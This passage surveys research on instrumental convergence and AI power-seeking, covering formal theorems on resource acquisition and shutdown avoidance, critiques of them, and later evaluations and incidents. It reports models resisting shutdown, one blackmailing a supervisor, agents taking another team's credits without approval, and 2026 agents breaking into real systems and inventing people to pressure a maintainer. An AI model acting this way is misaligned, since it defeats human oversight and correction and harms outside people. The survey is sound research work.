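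Theorem 1 covers an agent that is indifferent to region h. If some optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in h, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from h. To prove this, suppose that the optimal strategy b does nothing productive in h, and let c be the same strategy with the cheap lunch added. The lunch uses only idle resources and gives them back, so the agent can do everything else exactly as before. All the other regions end up in the same states. Region h may end up in a different one, but the agent doesn't care, and therefore:

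U(c) = U(b)

Since b was optimal, c is too. This shows only that the agent wouldn't mind taking the resources, because leaving h alone might be equally good.

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which leaving h alone is worse. Let u be the most utility the agent can get from the other regions without using anything from h. Suppose a plan b for those regions has utility U(b) > u, and a cheap lunch in h would supply the extra resources b needs. Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from h. Because the agent is indifferent to h, the region adds the same amount k to its utility whatever happens there. With the cheap lunch, the agent gets U(b) + k. If it takes nothing from h, it gets at most u + k, which is less.

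In Theorem 3, the agent may care about h. Let Δ (delta) be the difference in value, for the agent, between the best and worst possible states of h. Every optimal strategy still takes new resources from h if:

U(b) > u + Δ

The agent can lose at most Δ in h, which would happen if h went from its best possible state to its worst. The inequality means that the agent gains more than Δ elsewhere. Similarly, people who are fond of an oak will cut it down if the wood is worth more to them than the living tree could ever be.

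The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that readers who find Omohundro's argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The model is still useful because it shows which facts the conclusion depends on. An agent that doesn't care about us will take something from our region if doing so yields at least as many resources as it uses and provides something useful that the agent couldn't otherwise have had.

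### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe in which every region is a row of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. At each step it can burn at most one cell and flip at most one cell in each region. Its utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by how much it values each region.

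Suppose there are two regions of four bits, and the agent starts with no energy. It values each 1 in the first region at 1 unit and is indifferent to the second. The first region begins as 0, 0, 0, 1, so the starting score is 1. If the agent can't use the second region, it can get energy only by burning bits in the first, which could otherwise count toward its score. Its best plan is to burn one 0 and use the energy to turn another into a 1, which leaves X, 1, 0, 1 and a score of 2. Burning the last 0 would yield more energy but leave no 0 to turn into a 1.

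With the second region available, the agent can do better:

| Step | Valued region | Ignored region | Energy left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | X, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | X, X, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 1 | X, X, X, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | X, X, X, 1 | 0 | 4 |

Here u is 2 and U(b) is 4, so Theorem 2 applies, and every optimal strategy takes energy from the ignored region. The agent needs to burn three of its bits to reach a score of 4. It could burn the fourth without losing anything but has no reason to, which is the situation Theorem 1 describes.

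By Theorem 3, caring a little about the second region wouldn't protect it. The agent gains 2 units by using that region's bits, so it will take at least one as long as Δ is less than 2. If it values each 1 there at w units, the region's best state is worth 4w and its worst is worth 0, so Δ is 4w, and the theorem applies whenever w is less than 0.5. We can check this by comparing the agent's best total for each number of bits it might burn in the second region:

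| Value of each 1 in the second region (w) | Burn none | Burn one | Burn three | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 | Burn three |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 4.8 | Burn one |
| 1.2 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 5.2 | Burn none |

(Burning two is never better than burning one, because burning one bit in each region already raises the first region's score to 3.) When w is 0.8, Δ is 3.2 and Theorem 3 doesn't apply, but the agent takes a bit anyway. The theorem gives a level of concern too low to protect the region, but not one high enough to protect it. In this example, the whole region is safe only if the agent values the region's bits at least as much as its own.

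An agent may also interfere with a region it cares about. In the Bit Universe, an agent that cares about a region wants it full of 1s. If the people living there preferred the pattern 0, 1, 1, 0, the agent would change or burn at least one of their 0s. Similarly, Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that a real AI whose values differed from ours might rebuild Earth in ways its inhabitants hated, even if it cared a great deal about Earth.

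### From taking something to ruining a region

The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes at least one productive action in the region. On Earth, this could mean collecting sunlight in an empty desert or buying something at a fair price. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their agent would trade with humans if trade brought in more resources than force did.

How much the agent takes depends partly on how much it can use. In the example, the agent stops after three bits because it runs out of 0s to change. But if the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the ignored region has bits, every optimal strategy burns all of the ignored region's bits or all but one. An AI whose goal was to calculate pi forever would be in this position, but one with a limited goal might not be.

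Whether an AI would take resources also depends on how much it would use up to get them. The physicist Frank Tipler has argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that an AI could take the resources of both space and Earth, and would spare Earth only if taking its resources used up more than they were worth. They find this implausible because a square meter of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold around 100 million more. This is a reasonable answer to Tipler, but it relies on facts about Earth that aren't in the theorems. The theorems also leave out the resources needed for storage and guarding, because in the model an AI can keep anything left in the pool without using up other resources.

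The model's agent is an idealization because it always finds the best strategy, which no real system could do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model can't show when an agent with limited abilities would start to behave this way, though they expect a powerful one to strip a region of its resources if it could work out how. Their agent also stands outside the universe it acts on. This makes the model awkward for studying survival, since nothing in the universe can destroy the agent unless someone adds a special rule.

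The model also assumes that the agent values each region separately, though the proofs need only the value of h to be separate from the value of everything else. Many goals meet this condition, but not all. An AI that wanted to build a paradise in another galaxy for the people now on Earth would defeat its purpose by stripping Earth, because the paradise would be worthless without them. Because the model counts only the final state, it also can't easily represent an agent that objects to stealing in itself rather than to its results.

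These assumptions limit what the theorems can prove about real AIs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that results that rest on such specific assumptions give only limited support to a thesis about a wide range of goals and situations. A commenter on *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, an informal guide to the paper, pointed out that nobody can prove the thesis mathematically because it is a claim about the world, but still expected instrumental convergence to appear in many such models and to matter in reality. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds it plausible but hardly new that an AI indifferent to humans would treat them badly, and asks why designers would give the human region so little weight.

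The model also has no real place for rivals, since other agents can exist in it only as parts of a region whose behavior the main agent can predict. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks what would change if several superintelligences competed for what humans produce. None of them cares about human welfare, but people can move from one AI's territory to another's. An AI that took everything would drive its people away and lose its future income, so it has a reason to take less.

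Thompson thinks even an AI without rivals might not seize everything people own if it were patient. Suppose, with invented figures, that seizing it all would bring in 300 units once, while taking part of what people produce would bring in 60 units a year. The second policy brings in as much after five years and more after that. This is compatible with Theorem 2, since the yearly 60 units are also resources from the human region. But the policy makes sense only while people produce more for the AI than its own machines could with the same land and energy, and a superintelligence might soon build machines that produce more than people do.

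Competition for human output also might not slow an AI's expansion into space, because an empty galaxy has no inhabitants who could flee to a competitor.

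## Do the formal results show that AIs would seek catastrophic power?

An AI that had a use for every star might still leave them alone if taking them conflicted with something else it wanted. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems cover such conflicts, but only once someone has specified how much the AI cares about each region. More recent theorems are about what an AI would probably do when almost nothing is known about its goals.

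### Counting reward functions

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments, an agent would do best to keep its options open under most of the goals it could have. They used a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where AI systems learn from rewards. In this model, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that determines the chances of each possible next state. A reward function gives every state a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can over time. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards. An agent with γ near 0 cares only about the next step, and it cares more about the long run as γ approaches 1.

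Turner and colleagues assume that the agent always finds an optimal policy, a way of choosing actions that collects the most reward possible. They keep the world the same, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an AI can either shut down or stay on. Shutting down leads to one final outcome, Off. Staying on lets the AI choose among three others, A, B and C. It cares only about the long run, so it picks the final outcome with the highest reward. If we draw the four rewards independently from the same distribution, each outcome has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best. Three of the four require staying on, so the AI has a 3 in 4 chance of staying on.

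The theorems don't require the rewards to be drawn independently. For example, a reward function might give 4 to Off, 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to C. An AI with these rewards would shut down. But there are 24 ways to assign the same four numbers to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them the 4 goes to A, B or C, so the AI would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues proved that in environments like this one, at least half of the rearrangements of any reward function favor avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three quarters for a small environment of the same kind. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

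Power, in this theory, is the ability to achieve a range of goals. Turner and colleagues measure it by how well the agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onward, R(s) is the reward for state s, and E averages over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The fraction (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over time into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, Off has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An AI that has stayed on and can still choose among A, B and C has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

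In some environments, most agents choose the action that leads to less POWER. In one of the paper's examples, one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, but the lower-POWER action is optimal with probability 2/3 because getting the extra POWER would be a detour for most reward functions.

The proofs are about keeping options open, not taking resources or control away from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but say they don't yet understand formally when seeking POWER disempowers others. They also point out that trained systems are rarely optimal and often can't observe the whole state of the world. Turner and Tadepalli later dropped the assumption of optimality and proved theorems about "retargetable" decision-makers, roughly those that could be redirected toward many different outcomes by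 changing some setting, such as the reward function.

### What counts as one outcome?

The figure of 3/4 depends on how we divide possible futures into outcomes. If m outcomes follow shutdown and k follow staying on, and all the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, the AI stays on with probability k/(k + m):

| How we count | Outcomes after shutdown (m) | Outcomes after staying on (k) | Probability of staying on |
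|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| A, B and C are really one outcome | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Off comes in nine versions | 9 | 3 | 25% |
| Staying on leads to 999,999 outcomes | 1 | 999,999 | 99.9999% |

The odds against Pac-Man dying immediately are very long partly because of how the model counts outcomes. The "game over" screen shows where everything was when Pac-Man died, so dying a little later in another corner of the maze counts as a different outcome. Some of the thousands of outcomes that favor not dying now are therefore later deaths.

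Thorstad objects to counting states by imagining that Off is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of states that the AI can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it, so developers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. This seems absurd because a sophisticated AI would notice that the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. But then the number of states on each side tells us little about whether the AI would prefer shutting down to staying on.

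This objection to the counting is convincing, but an AI could still have another reason to stay on. An AI that wants to calculate pi would have no use for Dreamland, however large, because none of Dreamland's states contains the digits the AI wants. It would stay on because the outcome it values most requires a working AI. This is Omohundro's and Bostrom's original argument, but it depends on what the AI wants, which the counting was supposed to let us ignore.

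### Would an AI pay any price for power?

Thorstad objects more generally that predictions of catastrophe need a stronger claim than anyone has adequately defended. He distinguishes three claims. The first is that power would be useful to a wide range of agents, the second is that these agents would be likely to pursue it, and the third is that they would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. We can call these claims usefulness, pursuit and catastrophic pursuit.

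Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people want to be richer, but far fewer would rob a bank. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and most people wouldn't enjoy ruling it.

Whether an AI would pursue power catastrophically, rather than just find it useful, depends on a trade-off like the one in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem. If G is what an AI would gain by disempowering humanity and D is how bad it considers the disempowerment itself, usefulness requires only that G is above 0, but catastrophic pursuit requires G to be greater than D. For a slightly misaligned AI, such as one that values people drinking green tea a little too much, G would be far below D. For G to exceed D, the AI must either care far too little about disempowering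 people, which Thorstad calls catastrophic underweighting, or care so much about something else that G outweighs a reasonable D, which he calls rapid swamping.

Informal arguments for catastrophic pursuit often appeal to mistakes in training. When researchers rewarded a simulated agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these agents were very simple, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider giving everyone tumors to speed up the research. A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what a far more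 powerful system would do, but Thorstad is right that the simple agents' mistakes are very different from world domination.

The size of the cosmos makes swamping more plausible than these examples suggest. Suppose a hundred billion billion stars are within reach, and an AI values each star it can use at 1 unit but considers disempowering humanity a billion billion times as bad as losing a star. If taking over were the only way to reach the stars, the AI would still do it, because G would be a hundred times D. The result would be different if each additional star added less value than the last, or if the AI refused to disempower people whatever the gain. Thorstad suggests limits of both kinds in his 2024 paper and says that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain why such limits would fail.

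### The rearranged values

Thorstad argues that Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't show that AIs would seek catastrophic power either. Resisting shutdown would help an AI that was already trying to disempower humanity, but this doesn't explain why it would try. Disempowering people might even reduce the AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with. Thorstad raises the same objection to the later theorems of Turner and Tadepalli and of Krakovna and Kramar, which also concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown.

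Thorstad also objects to rearranging the values. An AI acts on the values it has, so other arrangements matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. He imagines meeting an old lady whom he could help, rob, blackmail or murder, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange these numbers, 18 make a crime the best choice, the same number that favored staying on in the shutdown example. Nobody would conclude that Thorstad has a 75 percent chance of committing a crime, because his upbringing didn't shape his values at random.

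Turner and Tadepalli speculate that the rearrangements could matter for advanced systems because changing the rewards in training would change a system's goals, much as rewarding a person for different activities would change their priorities. Most settings of the reward function would then produce an AI that seeks power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they proved, and that developers don't choose the settings blindly.

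How much this matters depends on how reliable training is. Suppose the intended values favor shutting down, and training gives an AI those values 99 percent of the time and a random rearrangement of them the other 1 percent. In the four-outcome example, the AI would stay on with probability 0.01 × 0.75, or 0.75 percent. If training worked only half the time, the figure would be 37.5 percent. Only the factor of 0.75 comes from the theorem, so the failure rate has to be estimated from evidence about training.

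### Power as a wider choice of lotteries

Tarsney defends part of the idea that Thorstad criticizes. In his model, an agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. At each position, the agent has a set of lotteries to choose from, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. It chooses the one with the highest expected utility. Unlike Turner and colleagues, Tarsney doesn't assume that the agent collects rewards step by step.

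Tarsney represents our ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. The draw doesn't favor any outcome in advance, it could produce practically any utility function, and it never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally. An instrumental goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the option that serves it as to choose the alternative. The goal is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that option, and absolutely convergent if the agent is practically certain to. In each case, this must be true for every way of drawing utility functions that meets the three conditions.

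An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He considers four definitions of "wider":

| A position gives more power than another if ... | How convergent this kind of power is |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some new ones | Strictly |
| It extends the set of lotteries in every direction | Absolutely |
| It offers all the same lotteries and some new ones, once we relabel the outcomes | Only weakly |
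| It extends the set in every direction, once we relabel the outcomes | Strictly |

An agent with extra lotteries can still choose the old ones, so it can't do worse, and with some utility functions it will do better. If the set of lotteries grows in every direction, the agent can shift a little more probability to outcomes it prefers, so any agent with preferences does better.

Survival roughly fits the first definition, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could perhaps get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information fits too, because the agent can ignore it. Resources such as money and energy fit less neatly, since they would have to help with every possible goal.

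Real choices rarely match these definitions, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can fill this gap completely. In a version of his example with four outcomes, the agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto removes any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The boost raises the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the others. The expected utilities are:

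| Agent | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent prefers the veto because it wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other agent prefers the boost because it wants its one good outcome. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose, even if we rank the options by power.

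### Gallow and Sharadin

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also gives an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, random desires but finds much less convergence. Sia is biased toward leaving less to chance, toward keeping her desires unchanged, and toward choices that give her more choices later. Gallow finds no bias toward survival, better thinking, better technology or resources. A "bias" here is quite weak, since it means only that when Sia has n options, her chance of choosing a particular one is better than 1/n. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals.

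Gallow and Tarsney disagree about survival partly because they treat death differently. Gallow allows Sia to have desires about worlds in which she doesn't exist, just as people can wish they had never been born. Dying is then a different outcome from surviving but doing nothing, and Sia might prefer to die. Tarsney's argument for survival treats the two as roughly the same outcome. This is reasonable for an AI that cares only about the number of paperclips, because its death matters to it only through its effect on that number.

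Like Thorstad, Gallow thinks something can be valuable to have without being rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because he values his time more. If Sia wanted only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, developing advanced technology first would just keep you waiting. A common reply is that a superintelligence could get resources so easily that it would have little reason not to. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the drawbacks are small for Sia without knowing her desires. This is a good answer if her desires could be about anything, including her own actions. It is less persuasive for an AI that cares only about results, because the drawback of getting resources is then mainly that it uses time, matter and energy the AI could have used for something else, and we can estimate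 those.

The lack of a bias toward resources may also be due to how Gallow represents decisions. Such a bias can appear in a model only if some actions produce things that later actions can use.

Gallow also warns against making power convergent by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue your ends with no downside, it is always useful, but so are birthday candles with no downside. Tarsney concedes that some of his proofs are elementary but thinks the results are still informative. If a more powerful position always has higher expected utility for an agent, we can predict that the agent will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to reach it. That prediction doesn't follow from saying that power is useful when it has no downside.

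Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges an earlier step in Bostrom's argument, the claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources would promote almost any goal a superintelligence could have. Putting up an umbrella full of holes clearly doesn't promote the goal of staying dry, but other cases are harder, and philosophers disagree about what it means to promote a goal. Probabilistic accounts appeal to how an action affects the chance of achieving the goal, while fit-based accounts appeal to how well the action fits the goal. Sharadin argues that both kinds of account undermine the claim about extreme amounts of resources.

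Tarsney's framework avoids this objection because it doesn't use the concept of promotion. An agent that maximizes expected utility will take a star if taking it leads to a better lottery than leaving it, whether or not philosophers would say that this promotes its goal. But the prediction applies only to agents that choose in this way, which Tarsney admits is a substantive assumption. Even if Sharadin is wrong, Bostrom's argument shows only that AIs have *a* reason to seek resources. Other reasons may outweigh it, just as Thorstad has a reason to rob a bank but stronger reasons not to.

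### An unclaimed cosmos

Tarsney's results are more useful for prediction when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can bring about its favorite outcome, so it doesn't need to choose between a veto and a boost. No position has higher expected utility for any agent. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the probabilities an agent can achieve make only small changes in expected utility.

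We can work out how much risk an agent would accept to get absolute power. Let its best outcome be worth 1 and its worst be worth 0. It can keep a safe position worth u, or try for absolute power and end up with its worst outcome with probability p. It will try if:

1 − p > u

If the safe position is worth 0.3, the agent will accept any risk below 70 percent, but if it is worth 0.99, the agent will accept only risks below 1 percent. An AI that is already getting almost everything it wants may therefore decide not to gamble.

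In a world with many competing powers, like the present one, nobody can get close to absolute power, and trying to is dangerous. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence might be of little use for predicting how AIs would behave in such a world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without obliterating all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people in them. Its competitors may also be able to fight back.

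A singleton in an unclaimed cosmos has no competitors, so it might lose little more than a few probes if it failed to settle another galaxy. Expanding would also close off very few options. The AI could still leave a galaxy untouched after reaching it, but if it waits too long, the expansion of the universe may carry the galaxy out of reach. Expanding therefore comes close to meeting Tarsney's first definition of power, in which the agent keeps all its old lotteries and gains new ones. The match isn't exact, because probes use some energy and the AI might lose control of distant copies of itself.

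The comparison with robbing a bank is also weaker because nobody owns the distant galaxies and, as far as we know, nobody lives in them. Thorstad won't rob the bank because he cares about the law and the people the robbery would hurt. An AI with enough scruples to protect everyone on Earth might feel as free to take the galaxies as an honest person would to take gold from an uninhabited desert. If it then filled them with worthless things, the result would be the Earth reserve. The AI could cause an existential catastrophe without deciding that power was worth harming anyone for. To prevent this, its concern for people would have to include what their descendants might have done with the galaxies.

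Tarsney points out that one agent's power doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms, but each would give way to anyone who asked for something else, then each has absolute power over the toppings. Similarly, an AI could expand and still hand over a galaxy whenever people asked for one. But if the AI and humanity wanted different things from the same galaxy and neither would give way, the AI's power over it would reduce humanity's.

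The formal results support only a conditional prediction. If a singleton maximizes expected utility, cares about what happens far away and has no strong objection to expanding, it will probably expand as long as doing so takes few resources. The theorems don't establish how likely developers are to build such an AI. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs' goals would be close to random, and he allows that AIs might predictably have values that make them avoid power. He also says that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. Whether the chance is anywhere near that high depends on how training shapes an AI's goals.

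## Do today's AI systems seek resources and power as means?

Nobody can yet reliably read an AI's goals from its internal workings, so most of the evidence comes from watching what AI systems do when breaking a rule would help them. The same behavior can have very different explanations. Suppose a company asks an AI to finish a calculation by Friday, and the AI uses another department's computers without permission. It may have used them as a means to the task, because it needed them to meet the deadline. It may have been gathering a surplus, taking far more than it needed in case they proved useful later. Or it may have long-range goals of its own, and want computers for a purpose that nobody gave it and that will still matter to it after Friday.

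An AI that expanded across the cosmos would gather far more resources than any ordinary task needs. Acquiring something because it helps with a task is much less alarming but still relevant, since the instrumental convergence thesis predicts that AIs will do things because they are useful for achieving their goals.

### What models write

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called InstrumentalEval. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) describes it as a set of 76 tasks that might lead a language model to reason about things like avoiding shutdown, copying itself or hiding unwanted behavior. A second model scores each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as instrumental.

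Alparslan and colleagues used the test to see whether reinforcement learning makes such responses more common. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 snapshots of one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from different points in its later training. During reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

| Point in training | Instrumental responses | Rate |
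|---|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 19 of 76 | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 29 of 76 | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 35 of 76 | 46.1% |
| At the end of reinforcement learning | 9 of 76 | 11.8% |

After rising, the rate ended at less than half its starting level. It should have kept rising if rewarding a model for results steadily made it more likely to seek power. In a preliminary test of a larger version of the model, the rate also fell, from 35.5 percent to 22.4 percent.

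The early peak is doubtful, because a second judge agreed with the first on only 55 percent of the responses at step 200, compared with 88 percent at the end. The later fall may also be partly an artifact, because Alparslan and colleagues cut off responses at a fixed length, and a model that had learned to think for longer might have reached the limit before proposing anything. The training also rewarded solving short problems, and acquiring money or avoiding shutdown doesn't help a model solve those. Training on projects that last for months might have a different effect.

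### What models do

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) scored models on their actions instead of their words. They gave ten models seven workplace computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud services are about to slow down because its budget has run short. The model can request an extension, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Each model attempted every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

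The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The rate depended heavily on the conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but success is critical | 1.9% |
| The same, but the policy is vague | 6.7% |
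| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

When the policy allowed the shortcut, models took it far more often if it would help them finish the task, as we would expect if they choose actions because they are useful. Telling them that success was critical made no difference, but making success impossible without the shortcut made them take it about nine times as often.

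Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that in 83 of the 86 runs with shortcuts, the model took the shortcut to complete its assignment. In 74 of those 83 runs, it had tried the official procedure first. In one run, the model GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and transferred that amount. In the same situation, GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

The 5.1 percent figure overstates disobedience because it includes runs in which the shortcut was allowed. It could also understate what models would do outside a test. Only 11 transcripts clearly showed a model suspecting that it was being tested, but others could have suspected this without mentioning it. The models also didn't seem very determined to take the shortcut. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition with the Gemini models on three tasks, a reminder of the policy reduced the shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs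 to 4 of 18.

### Resisting shutdown

Survival is one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, and researchers can test for it by telling a model that it is about to be shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues that he considers the most comprehensive so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems, using a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

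Those models had been told to finish the problems and hadn't been told that shutdown mattered more. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the researchers explained that it should comply even if this interrupted its work. Telling it that the shutdown instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction" brought the rate to 2 percent.

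Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that unclear instructions could explain the models' resistance to shutdown. Thorstad reports that the team eliminated this resistance in three leading models by also telling them how to shut themselves down. The models complied even when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. They also complied every time when asked after finishing the problems.

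These results are evidence against survival as a final goal, but they fit instrumental convergence well. A model that resists shutdown while it has problems left to solve, and complies once it has finished, is treating survival as a means, which is all Bostrom's argument requires.

How reassuring this should be is still disputed. If clear instructions reliably work, developers can tell a model which of its instructions matters most. But they would have to anticipate every action that would be useful to the model but that it shouldn't take, and an instruction about shutdown wouldn't stop it from taking another team's credits. Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about existential risk from the experiment, because it used a single task in which resisting harmed nobody, and one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made clearer.

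The behavior in some other tests is harder to explain by an assigned task. In an experiment by Lynch and colleagues (2025), Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. Most of the models that Lynch and colleagues tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would have the same priorities. The researchers suspected a mix of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* places this behavior alongside experiments in which models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive.

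The experiments with no assigned goal come closest to showing that models have goals of their own. But the blackmail scenario resembles a thriller, and a model trained on a lot of fiction may be playing the part of a threatened AI. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues point out that role-play makes such results hard to interpret. They also cite Hopman and colleagues, who looked for models secretly pursuing their own goals in realistic settings and found low rates of this behavior.

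### The incidents of 2026

Role-play explains an AI's behavior less fully when the AI acts on real people. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

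AISI concluded that the agent had acted to complete its assigned task and that its deception was a by-product. Some prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to believe no permitted solution existed. These mistakes can't fully explain its behavior, because the agent also went out of bounds in some runs where it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. Nobody had explicitly told it to leave outsiders alone.

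Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records, covering seven runs in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious. Dividing the number of incidents by that total wouldn't give a useful rate, because in a great many of the transcripts the model had no opportunity to do anything similar.

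In July, Anthropic attributed the first three incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. It revised this view in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. It also thinks they were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It found no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task".

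One part of the Mythos 5 incident looks like resource-seeking. The model briefly tried to obtain cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an account for its attack. When it couldn't get the money, it found another way to open an account and continued the exercise. Mythos 5 sought money, an account and access to other people's systems, each as a means to something else, much as Bostrom's pi calculator would seek electricity and chips.

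Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 much more likely to say so, but didn't significantly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the internet was real stopped it from pursuing its original plan, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to carry it out. An internal research model behaved differently when the instructions let it end a broken exercise without penalty. It then quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone offline. A system with its own reasons for breaking into computers would have been less likely to quit so readily.

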